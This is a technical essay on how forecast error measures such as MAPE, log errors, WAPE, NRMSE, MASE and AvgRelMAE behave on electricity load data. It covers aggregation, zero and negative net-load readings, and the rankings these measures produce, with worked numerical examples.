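Under MAPE, the best forecast for the total is almost twice the sum of the best forecasts for the parts. This is because the total is less uncertain in relative terms than its parts, so its best forecast is closer to its mean. A forecaster could therefore minimise the expected error on every line of a report and still produce figures that do not add up.

The size of the gap depends on how the series move together. When Kolassa gave the two series a correlation of 0.78, the MAPE optimum for the total fell to 1.667, closer to the sum of 1.386. With a correlation of −0.66, the optimum rose to 3.556. There would be no gap if the two loads always rose and fell in exact proportion, because adding them would not reduce the relative uncertainty.

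For the 1,000 independent households, a log measure applied to the total favours a forecast of about 1,277 kW, which is almost the mean. The same measure applied to each household favours forecasts that add up to 1,000 kW. If a supplier uses one log measure at both levels, the household forecasts that score best will therefore not add up to the total forecast that scores best.

Kolassa compares this with forecasting the 95th percentile, the level that demand will exceed only 5% of the time. Few people would expect the percentiles for several sites to add up to the percentile for their total, since the sites rarely all peak together. He sees no more reason to expect it of forecasts that minimise MAPE. An analyst could search for the coherent forecasts with the lowest expected MAPE, but Kolassa thinks this would reveal "a deep confusion about what we want". He prefers to forecast the joint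 distribution of all the series and derive each number from it, though he acknowledges that measures for scoring joint distributions are still at an early stage.

### Correcting from the log scale to the mean

Many forecasters fit their models to the logarithm of the data and then take the exponential of the prediction. If the model minimises squared error on the log scale, this gives the geometric mean. To recover the mean, write ln A = μ + e, where e is the error on the log scale. Then

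E[A] = exp(μ) · E[exp(e)]

If e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the second factor is exp(σ²/2). For the 1,000 households it is 1.28, and multiplying each forecast by it raises the total from 1,000 to 1,278 kW.

The correction requires an accurate estimate of σ. If the true value is 0.8 and the forecaster uses 0.7, the total is still 7% too low. The formula also assumes that the load is lognormal. For an exponentially distributed load, the variance of the logarithm is 1.645, so the correction multiplies the geometric mean by 2.28 and the result is 28% too high.

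Statisticians can avoid assuming a shape for the error distribution by averaging exp(e), the ratio of actual to forecast, over past forecasts. This method, called smearing, works well if the ratio varies by the same amount at all times and for all customers. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) warns that a single smearing factor can otherwise leave a persistent error. Household load has this problem, as Kuusela and colleagues found that its log variance changes with the time of day and differs widely between homes. The lognormal curve they fitted to the variances puts about two thirds of homes between 0.41 and 1.02, which correspond to correction factors of 1.23 and 1.67. A single factor for all homes might give the right total, but it would forecast too much load for steady homes and too little for erratic ones.

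*Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) found the same problem in forecasts of Amazon device sales. Linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks fitted to log sales all forecast too low. A single smearing factor reduced the bias by up to half. More then calculated separate factors for small and large predictions, which ranged from 1.02 to 2.53. In the best case, these reduced a weighted percentage error for forecasts 12 weeks ahead from 39% to 25%. At 24 weeks, however, the correction turned under-forecasts into smaller over-forecasts, probably because factors learned from past data do not fit later data perfectly.

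A model can also learn the correction during training. In *TranSUN*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a second output to a model fitted to logarithms and trained it to predict the ratio of the actual value to the uncorrected forecast. On eight artificial distributions, the ordinary log models were 2% to 53% too low on average, while the corrected ones were within 0.7% of the mean. The actual value has to be the numerator of the ratio, because if the second output learns forecast over actual, dividing by it gives 1/E[1/A], which is lower than the mean.

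Some applications gain little from a correction. In a test on financial volatility, *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (2026) finds only a small improvement from smearing, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. The case for correction is stronger when forecasts have to add up. In *Forecast Reconciliation*, Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020) studied methods that adjust separate forecasts so that they do. On Australian tourism data, correcting the bias and then reconciling the forecasts worked better than doing either alone.

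### Scoring the mean directly

The simpler remedy is to tell forecasters that the target is the mean and to score them with squared error. Kolassa recommends this for coherent forecasts. It requires no assumption about the distribution, and forecasters can still fit their models to logarithms if they correct the results. However, a few large loads or high readings can dominate the score.

This weakness also makes models harder to train. More found that most models fitted to raw sales by squared error did worse than the log models, and many forecast far too high. More blames the skewness of the data, since sales on a few days such as Black Friday were much higher than usual. Yu and colleagues likewise found that a model trained by squared error on skewed data had difficulty converging.

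Kolassa calls squared error, with its weighted versions, the only measure whose optimal forecasts add up, but this is too strong. Tyralis and Papacharalampous describe a whole class of measures that have the mean as their optimum. Two of them are the Poisson deviance and the gamma deviance, which for a single forecast are

Poisson: 2 · [A · ln(A/F) − A + F]

Gamma: 2 · [A/F − ln(A/F) − 1]

Apart from a factor of 2, the part of the expected gamma deviance that depends on the forecast F is E[A]/F + ln F. Its derivative, −E[A]/F² + 1/F, is zero when F = E[A]. More obtained the best results on raw sales with measures from this family.

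The gamma deviance depends only on the ratio of actual to forecast, as log measures do, but it penalises under-forecasts more than over-forecasts by the same factor. For a load of 100 kW, a forecast of 50 kW scores 0.61 and a forecast of 200 kW scores 0.39. This asymmetry raises the optimal forecast from the geometric mean to the mean. A relative measure can therefore avoid the shortfall in totals, but it still gives small customers most of the weight. In the portfolio of a factory and a workshop, the workshop contributes 98% of the gamma deviance, 14% of the Poisson deviance and 0.04% of the squared error, although all three measures have the same optimal forecast.

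## Zero, near-zero and negative readings

MAPE and the log ratio work only for positive readings. A whole country's demand is nearly always positive, but smaller loads often have zero or negative readings, and rooftop solar has begun to push the demand of entire regions below zero.

### Where these readings come from

A meter can record zero because nobody is using electricity, as in an empty house with the main switch off or a workshop that shuts down overnight. It also records zero during an outage, even if customers wanted electricity. If a meter reports only whole kilowatt-hours, it can also round small amounts of consumption to zero.

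Some zeros in a dataset are not measurements. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (Benziane, Lardeux et al., 2025) filled every gap in its retail sales data with a zero. Zero is a reasonable guess when a product has no recorded sales, but not when an electricity meter has lost its connection. In the ASHRAE contest, which covered 2,380 meters for electricity, chilled water, steam and hot water, the third-placed entrant removed zeros that occurred in the same period across a site. The fifth-placed team removed zeros and long runs of constant values. Both could clean only their training data, because the organisers withheld the test readings.

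Negative readings come from net load, which is demand minus local generation such as rooftop solar. In South Australia, operational demand (roughly, the demand that rooftop solar leaves for the grid to supply) fell to a record −263 MW in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Renewables supply more than half of quarterly energy supply* (2026) from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations* (2025) reports 112 hours of negative operational demand in the state between January and November 2025. These hours typically fall in spring, when mild weather keeps demand low and solar output is high.

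*Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* (Vorrath and Hannam, 2026) reports a grid demand reading of 2 MW in one state. *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand* (Goodlede, 2026) places the reading in South Australia at 1:30 pm on 31 August 2026.

### What happens at and below zero

The APE is undefined when the actual value is zero, even if the forecast is also zero, because it divides by the actual value. The log ratio is undefined when either the actual value or the forecast is zero, because zero has no logarithm.

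The table shows the effect of a forecast that is always 50 MW too high. The forecasts are invented, but three of the actual values are South Australian lows: the readings of 2 MW and −263 MW, and the −14 MW that PV Tech's *Australia’s solar PV and storage sectors drive record Q3 2025 performance* gives for the September quarter of 2025.

| A (MW) | F (MW) | APE | 100 · ln(F/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
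| 1,000 | 1,050 | 5% | +4.9 |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | +40.5 |
| 2 | 52 | 2,500% | +325.8 |
| 0 | 50 | Undefined | Undefined |
| −14 | 36 | −357% | Undefined |
| −263 | −213 | −19% | −21.1 |

A single near-zero reading can badly distort an average. If the other 47 half-hours of the day each had an error of 3%, the 2 MW reading would raise the day's MAPE from 3% to 55%. The mean absolute error in log points would rise less, from about 3 to about 10.

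When the reading is negative, the APE is also negative and falls as the forecast gets worse. For the reading of −14 MW, a forecast of 86 MW would have an APE of −714%, so a model trained to minimise the average would learn to make enormous errors. Dividing by the absolute value of A prevents this, but the percentage still depends on how close the reading is to zero. The log ratio is undefined if the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs. If both are negative, it has the wrong sign, so the over-forecast in the last row appears as an under-forecast.

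Net load near zero is the small difference between two large quantities. If rooftop solar met 99.9% of South Australia's demand and left 2 MW, total demand was roughly 2,000 MW. An excellent forecast of that total, with an error of only 1%, would be off by 20 MW, or 1,000% of the net load.

### Floors under the denominator

Many analysts avoid division by zero by replacing A in the denominator with a small constant, or floor, whenever A is below it. The score then depends on the floor. If the actual value is 0 and the forecast is 0.1 kWh, a floor of 0.01 gives an APE of 1,000% and a floor of 0.001 gives 10,000%. With nine other forecasts that each have an APE of 20%, the MAPE is 118% under the first floor and 1,018% under the second. A smaller floor can distort the MAPE more, even though it changes fewer readings.

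*A Predict-then-Correct Loop* (Lei, Ma and Jackson, 2026) defines its floor as "a small positive constant". It compares six existing forecasting methods with a reference model on Walmart products. On products with erratic sales and many zero days, five of the six had a lower MAE than the reference but a higher MAPE. The neural network N-BEATS, for example, had a 5% lower MAE and a 27% higher MAPE. The likelier cause is the tiny denominators on days with few or no sales. Lei and colleagues blame overfitting to sparse data, but overfitting would normally make the MAE worse too.

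A larger floor is easier to defend. With a floor of 0.5 kWh, the same false alarm of 0.1 kWh has an APE of 20%, and all readings below 0.5 kWh have the same weight per kilowatt-hour of error. An analyst could set the floor at the smallest load that matters in practice and report that floor with the result.

### Leaving out the zeros

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* that many commercial packages exclude zero periods when they report a MAPE. This hides errors in any load forecast for those periods. Suppose a home uses 1 kWh on half of all evenings and none on the others. One forecaster always predicts 1 kWh. Another predicts 0.9 kWh for the evenings with load and zero for the rest. If the zero evenings are excluded, the first has a MAPE of 0% and the second 10%, although their MAEs over all evenings are 0.5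 and 0.05 kWh.

Prestwich and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation. Customers bought a product in about one period out of five, almost always one unit at a time, so demand averaged 0.2 units per period. The researchers compared exponential smoothing, which averages past demand and gives recent periods more weight, with Croston's method, which separately smooths the size of purchases and the gaps between them. Forecasts differed from the true average by 37% with exponential smoothing and 16% with Croston's method. When they excluded the zeros and calculated MAPE, however, exponential smoothing scored slightly better, at 79.8% against 80.1%.

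This is because nearly every remaining period had a demand of 1 and a lower forecast. The APE was therefore 100 · (1 − F), so the MAPE depended only on the average level of the forecasts, not on how much they fluctuated. A constant forecast of 1, five times the true average demand, would have scored almost 0%. Excluding zeros can therefore replace MAPE's downward bias with a strong upward one.

For South Australia, excluding zero and negative readings would remove the sunny spring middays that give the grid operator the most trouble.

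Prestwich and colleagues suggest comparing each forecast with the mean of the process that generates the demand, and dividing by that mean. If the average demand is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.1, the error is 50% whether or not anybody bought the product. The mean is unknown in real data, so they suggest estimating it, for example with a moving average that extends before and after each period. The denominator is then zero only if every value in the window is zero. The method suits random purchases better than household load, because a long window would smooth away a regular evening peak and penalise a forecaster who predicted it.

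### Adding 1 before taking logarithms

RMSLE adds 1 to the forecast F and the actual value A before taking logs. This 1 has the same unit as the data, so the result changes with the unit. The table gives |ln(1 + F) − ln(1 + A)| for three errors.

| Forecast and actual value | Data in kWh | Data in Wh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.2 kWh | 0.154 | 0.691 |
| 0.1 and 0 kWh | 0.095 | 4.615 |
| 40 and 20 kWh | 0.669 | 0.693 |

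For readings far above 1, the offset hardly matters, and a forecast of twice the reading scores close to ln 2, or 0.693. For readings far below 1, the measure behaves like an ordinary absolute error. The false alarm in the second row is therefore the smallest of the three errors in kilowatt-hours but by far the largest in watt-hours.

The ASHRAE contest used RMSLE to limit the influence of very large meters, and its readings were in "kWh (or equivalent)", according to *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition*. For most commercial buildings, 1 kWh is a small amount, so the measure is close to a pure log ratio except when a meter reads almost nothing. But a forecast of 100 kWh for a reading of zero has a squared log error of 21.3. The winning team's score of 1.231 corresponds to a mean squared log error of 1.52, and such misses in only 7% of the readings would account for all of it.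 In watt-hours, each such miss would have a squared log error of 133. The top five scores ranged from 1.231 to 1.237, so the treatment of zeros could easily have affected who won the prizes.

Dividing each series by its own mean before adding 1 removes the dependence on the unit. For a home with a mean of 0.5 kWh, values of 0.4 and 0.2 kWh become 0.8 and 0.4, and the log difference after adding 1 is 0.251 in any unit. Benziane and colleagues scale the data for their models this way, but they add the 1 only if a series contains a zero, so a single zero changes how every other reading in the series is treated.

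Adding 1 before taking the logarithm does little to handle negative readings. If a home exports 0.5 kWh to the grid, ln(1 − 0.5) is defined, but the same reading in watt-hours gives ln(1 − 500), which is undefined.

### Measures with a maximum

sMAPE remains finite when exactly one of the two values is zero, but it is then always 200%. If a house is empty, a forecast of 0.001 kWh scores as badly as one of 5 kWh. When both values are zero the formula gives 0/0, which analysts usually count as zero error.

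Because their sales data contained values close to zero, Benziane and colleagues replaced the sum A + F in the denominator with A + F + 0.1 or 0.6, whichever is larger. With the usual multiplier of 200, a forecast of 0.1 for an actual value of zero then scores 33%. This is sensible for sales in whole units, but for load it makes the score depend on the unit of measurement again. If the 0.1 is in kilowatt-hours, the same forecast in watt-hours (100 against 0) scores 199.8%.

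Kim and Kim (2016) proposed taking the arctangent of each absolute percentage error, written as a fraction:

Mean arctangent absolute percentage error = (1/n) · Σ arctan(|F − A|/A)

If A and |F − A| are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, the APE is a slope and its arctangent is the corresponding angle, which cannot exceed π/2 (about 1.571). Small errors hardly change, so an APE of 10% becomes 0.0997, but 100% becomes 0.785 and 1,000% becomes 1.471. The measure does not depend on the unit and needs no floor, but it has the same weakness as sMAPE when the actual value is zero, because every positive forecast scores 1.571.

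The arctangent also reduces the downward bias but does not remove it, because an over-forecast can score up to 1.571 and an under-forecast of a positive load at most 0.785. For the fair die, whose mean is 3.5, the forecast with the lowest expected score is 3, compared with 2 under MAPE.

In a 2025 issue of Foresight, Slawek Smyl proposed msMAPE, a "sparse-proof" version of sMAPE for series with large values as well as series with many zeros. It requires nonnegative forecasts and actual values. Kolassa replied by calling for simulations to show how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

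Even a very simple case shows why this is good advice. Suppose a home uses 1 kWh on 70% of evenings and nothing on the other 30%, and the forecaster has to give the same number every time. These are the best forecasts under several measures, counting a correct forecast of zero as no error:

| Measure | Best forecast (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.70 |
| MAPE with a floor of 0.01 kWh | 0 |
| MAPE without the zeros | 1 |
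| RMSLE, data in kWh | 0.62 |
| RMSLE, data in Wh | 0.12 |
| sMAPE | 1 |
| Arctangent version | 1 |

The patches all produce a score in every case, but depending on the patch, the best-scoring forecast can be anywhere from zero to the highest possible load. Under MAPE, any floor below about 0.43 kWh makes zero the best forecast. Under sMAPE, the best forecast switches from 1 to 0 once the home is empty on more than half of the evenings, and under the arctangent version it switches at one third. An analyst who picks a patch only to stop the software from failing is also choosing which forecast scores best.

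### What remains for negative net load

None of these fixes suits a load that regularly crosses zero. Adding a constant large enough to make all the values positive produces an arbitrary percentage, because the result depends on the constant. For an actual value of 2 MW and a forecast of 52 MW, adding 500 MW to both gives an APE of 10%, and adding 1,000 MW gives 5%.

The MAE and RMSE in megawatts still work when demand is zero, near zero or negative, and they match the way operators make decisions. AEMO forecast South Australian demand of −237 MW for 1:30 pm on Christmas Day 2025. The market notice in WattClarity's *New lowest points for ‘Market Demand’ in both VIC and SA* (2025) lists three warning thresholds, at 34, −117 and −468 MW. The forecast was 120 MW below the second threshold and 231 MW above the third, so an error of 50 MW would not have changed the warning level, regardless of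 the percentage error.

To compare regions of different sizes, an analyst can divide the MAE or RMSE by a fixed positive quantity, such as each region's peak load. MASE, which divides by the average absolute error of a naive forecast, also works with negative values. WAPE works with occasional zeros, but its denominator, the sum of the actual values, can approach zero when exports offset consumption.

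Evaluators can also score demand and solar output separately, since neither is negative. Percentage errors still fail at night, when solar output is zero, and good scores for the parts do not guarantee a good forecast of net load. Suppose demand is 2,000 MW and rooftop solar produces 1,998 MW. If both forecasts are 5% too high, the errors almost cancel and the net load forecast is off by 0.1 MW. If the solar forecast is instead 5% too low, the net load forecast is off by almost 200 MW.

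## Pooled, scaled and benchmark-relative measures

MAPE divides each error by its own actual value, so it favours low forecasts, gives more weight to errors when demand is low, and is undefined when the actual value is zero. WAPE, NRMSE and MASE instead divide by one number for a whole series or portfolio, such as total demand, average load or the past error of a simple forecast. A single reading hardly changes this divisor, so dividing by it does not favour low forecasts. The divisor still determines which series get the most weight in an average.

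### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the absolute errors and divides the total by the sum of the actual values:

WAPE = 100 · Σ |F − A| / Σ A

For the portfolio of a factory and a workshop, the total error is 51 kW and the total demand is 1,002 kW, which gives a WAPE of 5.1%. The factory accounts for 50 of the 51 kW, or 98% of the WAPE. The MAPE is 27.5%.

WAPE is also an average of the APEs, weighted by each customer's share of demand. The factory has a weight of 99.8% and the workshop 0.2%, whereas MAPE gives them 50% each. Weighting by demand suits a supplier who buys power for both, but it makes WAPE almost useless for monitoring small customers. If the forecast for the workshop were 10 kW instead of 3 kW, its APE would be 400%, but WAPE would rise only to 5.8%.

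With many readings, total demand hardly depends on any one of them, so the median, which minimises the MAE, also minimises WAPE. *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) repeats an example in which demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50. The median is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a better MAPE. With few readings, WAPE keeps some of MAPE's bias towards low forecasts, and for a single reading they are identical. For a fair die, the best forecast under WAPE is 2 for one roll and 3 for two rolls scored together. Over a large number of rolls, all forecasts between 3 and 4 are practically equally good.

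Dividing errors by a total or an average assumes that the average is representative of the whole series. Hewamalage and colleagues warn in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that this assumption fails when the series has a strong trend. If a new housing estate's load grows from 100 to 500 kW during the test period and every forecast is 10% too high, the last error adds five times as much to the WAPE as the first.

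Analysts also use the name WAPE for a different calculation. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, calculate a WAPE for each series and then average the results. For the factory and the workshop, this gives 27.5% instead of 5.1%, because both customers have the same weight. A WAPE for many customers is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states whether they pooled errors within each series or across all of them.

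### NRMSE

The normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE) is the RMSE divided by a constant c:

NRMSE = 100 · RMSE / c

There is no standard choice of c. For the three feeder readings used earlier (40, 100 and 200 kW), the RMSE is 17.3 kW, and four common choices give these scores:

| Constant | Value | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reading | 200 kW | 8.7% |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 160 kW | 10.8% |
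| Mean | 113 kW | 15.3% |
| Standard deviation | 66 kW | 26.2% |

The same forecasts can therefore have an NRMSE of 9% or 26%. The range and the highest reading can also only grow as the record gets longer, so a model that is no more accurate tends to get a lower NRMSE over a year than over a week. When the RMSE is divided by the standard deviation and the result is written as a fraction, 1 − NRMSE² is the R² of the forecasts, the share of the load's variance that they explain, which is 0.93 here. An NRMSE of 100% on this scale means that the forecasts did no better than a constant forecast of the mean.

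The constant also affects comparisons between series. Suppose the factory's load averages 1,000 kW with a standard deviation of 50 kW, and its forecasts have an RMSE of 40 kW. The workshop's load averages 2 kW with a standard deviation of 1.5 kW, and its forecasts have an RMSE of 0.9 kW.

| | NRMSE, divided by mean | NRMSE, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4% | 80% |
| Workshop | 45% | 60% |

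The factory's forecasts look far better in one column because its load hardly varies and is easy to predict within a few per cent, but they look worse in the other because the model explains little of the variation that remains.

The NRMSE squares the errors, so the optimal forecast is the mean of the predictive distribution, whatever the constant c. An average of NRMSEs over several customers depends most on the series with the largest errors relative to c. If c is the mean load of each series, these are usually small, erratic loads. Zero readings cause no difficulty as long as c is well above zero.

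### MASE

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE of the forecasts by the MAE that a naive forecast would have had on past data. The simplest naive forecast repeats the previous reading. For seasonal data, it repeats the reading from m periods earlier, such as the same hour on the previous day. If there are T past readings,

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − m)) · Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋ₘ| ]

where the sum runs over the past readings from t = m + 1 to T.

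Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* because other measures often gave infinite or undefined values on ordinary data. They used four simple methods to forecast three series: an M3 competition series with repeated values, Disney's monthly stock returns, which included zeros and negative values, and monthly sales of a lubricant, many of which were zero. Of the measures they tried, only MASE avoided infinite and undefined values on all three series, and they recommended it as the standard measure. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports them because MASE fits the usual statistical tests of whether two methods are equally accurate, while several other measures do not meet the tests' assumptions. According to *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), MASE is now one of the most widely used measures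 in forecasting research.

MASE's divisor is known before the forecasts begin, so the optimal forecast is exactly the median, even for a single reading. Within a series, a 1 kW error counts the same whether the forecast is too high or too low, and whatever the level of demand.

A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than a naive forecast, because the divisor comes from an earlier period and often from a shorter horizon. Suppose an office building's load changes by an average of 3 kW from hour to hour, 8 kW from day to day at the same hour, and 4 kW from week to week. A day-ahead forecast with an MAE of 4 kW then has a MASE of 1.33, 0.5 or 1, depending on which divisor is used. The 1.33 comes from comparing a forecast made a day ahead with a naive forecast made only an hour ahead.

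Very regular series can dominate an average of MASEs. Consider a telecoms site with an almost constant load and a home with an irregular one:

| | Average load | Past naive error | MAE of forecasts | WAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms site | 50 kW | 0.1 kW | 0.5 kW | 1% | 5 |
| Home | 0.5 kW | 0.4 kW | 0.3 kW | 60% | 0.75 |

The telecoms site contributes 87% of the average MASE of 2.9, although its error is 1%, which few engineers would worry about. If the past load repeats exactly, the divisor is zero and MASE is undefined. Hyndman and Koehler's MASE therefore avoids MAPE's sensitivity to low demand but is sensitive to steady demand instead.

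Short histories also make the divisor unreliable. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated seasonal monthly series. With 200 months of history, the divisor typically varied by about 9% from one simulated series to another. With 24 months, which leave only 12 year-on-year differences to average, it varied by 33%.

### When a forecast of zero scores best

WAPE and MASE can be calculated when some readings are zero, but a useless forecast can score best on them. If more than half of the readings are zero, the median is also zero, so a forecast of zero has the best expected score on any measure based on absolute error.

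Suppose each of 1,000 homes uses 1 kWh on 40% of evenings and nothing on the others. Forecasting the mean, 0.4 kWh, for each home gives an expected absolute error of 0.48 kWh and a WAPE of about 120%. Forecasting zero gives an expected absolute error of 0.4 kWh and a WAPE of 100%. A supplier who chose the forecast with the lower WAPE would buy no electricity for homes that together use about 400 kWh every evening.

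Ebrahim and El-Kotory found the same effect with modern software. They mainly studied TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google Research pretrained on many kinds of time series and released in August 2026. One of their artificial processes had demand in only about 30% of periods. They scored several forecasts by MASE and by RMSSE, its squared-error counterpart. The ranges below cover four lengths of history, and the last column gives the average of F − A in the same units as MASE.

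| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Mean of past readings | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

By default, TimesFM-3 gives the median as its point forecast. At every length of history, this had a lower MASE than six methods designed for irregular demand, but a higher one than a forecast of zero. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the mean of the nine quantiles from the same model, given the same information, MASE rose by roughly a third and the bias almost vanished.

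### Dividing by a benchmark's error

A forecast can have a small percentage error and still be no better than a simple benchmark. In *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi cite a stock price model with a MAPE of 1.3%. The price moved by only about 1.2% on an average day, so repeating the previous day's price would have been slightly more accurate.

Benchmark-relative measures make this comparison directly. For each series, the analyst divides the method's MAE by the MAE of a benchmark over the same test period. A ratio r of 0.8 means that the method's errors were 20% smaller on average. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, looked for a way to judge forecasts that company experts had adjusted by hand, and found many existing measures unsuitable. Their solution, the average relative MAE, combines the ratios by a geometric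 mean:

AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ n · ln r / Σ n )

where n is the number of forecasts in each series.

Two ratios show why an ordinary mean misleads. Suppose the method's error is twice the benchmark's on one series and half the benchmark's on another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their ordinary mean is 1.25. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios become 0.5 and 2, and the mean is still 1.25, so each method appears to be 25% worse than the other. The logarithms of the ratios are +0.693 and −0.693, which sum to zero, so the geometric mean is exp(0), or 1, whichever method is the benchmark.

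The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. A third method with ratios of 1.1 on both series has a better ordinary mean than the first (1.1 against 1.25) but a worse geometric mean (1.1 against 1). Davydenko and Fildes point out that MASE averaged over series is an ordinary mean of such ratios, except that the naive forecast's error comes from past data. They argue that averaged MASE therefore makes the benchmark look too good.

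AvgRelMAE uses the same logarithm as the log ratio ln(F/A), but applies it to scores instead of readings. Readings can therefore be zero or negative. The measure fails only if one of the methods has no error at all over a whole series. The optimal forecast stays close to the median, provided that each series has more than a handful of forecasts. The size of the customer drops out completely, as this table for the factory and the workshop shows:

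| | MAPE | WAPE | AvgRelMAE against current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecasts | 27.5% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| Workshop's error halved | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Factory's error halved | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.71 |

Most of the reduction in MAPE comes from the workshop and nearly all of the reduction in WAPE comes from the factory, whereas AvgRelMAE weights the two improvements equally. Equal weighting is suitable for evaluating a forecasting method that should work on any series, but it does not reflect cost, since the error falls by 0.5 kW at the workshop and 25 kW at the factory.

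An older measure takes the geometric mean of the ratios of individual errors, without first averaging within each series. It is much less stable, because an almost exact forecast has a ratio close to zero, which has a large negative logarithm. If nine ratios are 1 and the tenth is 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.40, so one lucky forecast makes the method look 60% better than the benchmark. Chen and colleagues replace each ratio r with r/(1 + r), which always lies between 0 and 1, average the results, and convert the average b back with b/(1 − b). Ratios of 2 and 0.5 become 2/3 and 1/3, which average 1/2 and convert back to 1, as they should. The ten ratios in the earlier example now give 0.82. The formula caps the logarithm of the ratio at both ends, much as sMAPE caps ln(F/A).

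Benchmark-relative measures need a second set of forecasts for the same series, which a published study may not include. Changing the benchmark multiplies every method's AvgRelMAE by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking.

Forecasting competitions sometimes average scores across series before dividing by the benchmark's average. The M4 competition divided each method's average sMAPE by that of a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, did the same with MASE, and took the mean of the two ratios. This gives the most weight to series with high scores. If the benchmark's MASE is 4 on one series and 1 on another, and a method scores 2 on both, the ratio of the averages is 2/2.5, or 0.8. The separate ratios are 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1.

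### The measures compared

Each measure in the table summarizes forecasts for several series. WAPE pools the data from all the series, whereas NRMSE and MASE are calculated for each series and then averaged.

| Measure | Divides the error by | Optimal forecast | What counts most | Zero readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | Its own actual value | (−1)-median, never above the median | Hours and customers with low demand | Undefined |
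| Mean absolute log error | Nothing; uses ln(F/A) | Median | Hours and customers with low demand | Undefined |
| Root mean squared log error | Nothing; uses ln(F/A) | Geometric mean | Low demand, even more strongly | Undefined |
| WAPE | Sum of actual values | Median, with enough readings | Large customers and busy hours | Allowed, if total demand is positive |
| NRMSE | A constant, such as the mean load | Mean | Series with errors that are large relative to the constant | Allowed, if the constant is positive |
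| MASE | Past error of a naive forecast | Median | Series with a very regular past | Allowed, unless the past repeats exactly |
| AvgRelMAE | Benchmark's MAE | Close to the median | Series where the method and the benchmark differ most, whatever their size | Allowed, unless an MAE is zero |

### Does the choice change the ranking?

These differences matter less if the same model is best on every measure. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) tested this in a large empirical study and found "only small discrepancies" between measures, especially within the same category, such as percentage or scaled measures. Cerqueira et al. (2025), citing earlier work in *ModelRadar*, report that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough.

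Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. On a single series, MAE, WAPE, MASE and the relative MAE always rank methods in the same order, because each divides every method's MAE by the same number. They can disagree only when averaged over series of different sizes or regularity. The 2021 study compared average ranks, which discard the size of the errors and give every series the same influence. This removes most of the differences in weighting that the table describes, so the result is stronger evidence of agreement on ranks than on average scores.

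Ebrahim and El-Kotory seem to have found a counterexample. One of their artificial processes has a level of about 100 and a 12-month seasonal pattern that drifts over the years. They report that a seasonal naive forecast ranks first by MAPE and TimesFM-3 ranks second. AutoARIMA, a program that chooses a statistical model from a standard family, ranks first by MASE for every history of 48 months or more. They attribute the difference in rankings to MAPE's unequal treatment of over-forecasts and under-forecasts.

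Their own results point to a different cause. The MAPE figures are averages over four lengths of history, including 24 months, whereas the statement about MASE leaves out the shortest histories. Averaging MASE over the same four lengths gives:

| Method | MASE, 24 months | 48 | 96 | 200 | Average MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 2.36% |
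| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 2.80% |
| AutoARIMA | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 2.86% |

The two measures now give the same order, and the same three methods follow in both. AutoARIMA loses its lead because of the 24-month histories, which cover only two seasonal cycles and where it did not fit a seasonal model to any of the 200 series.

Asymmetry is also too weak to explain the reversal. With a forecast of 100, a miss of 3 has an APE of 3.1% if the forecast is too high and 2.9% if it is too low. Even if one method always forecast too high and another always too low, errors of this size would separate their MAPEs by only about 6%, whereas the seasonal naive forecast's MAPE is 18% lower than AutoARIMA's. A MAPE for each length of history would show whether the choice of measure changed which method did best, but there is no sign in the published figures that it did.

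The same check on the other seven processes without zeros shows one disagreement. On a series with an irregular trend, TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE, but a combination of three classical methods has the lowest average MASE, about 1% below that of TimesFM-3. That gap is well within the noise of the simulation. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also scored 1,000 real monthly series from M4, and the same four competition entries ranked highest under sMAPE and MASE, with only third and fourth place swapped. Their results, like those of the 2021 study, suggest that different measures rarely rank competent forecasts of well-behaved series differently.

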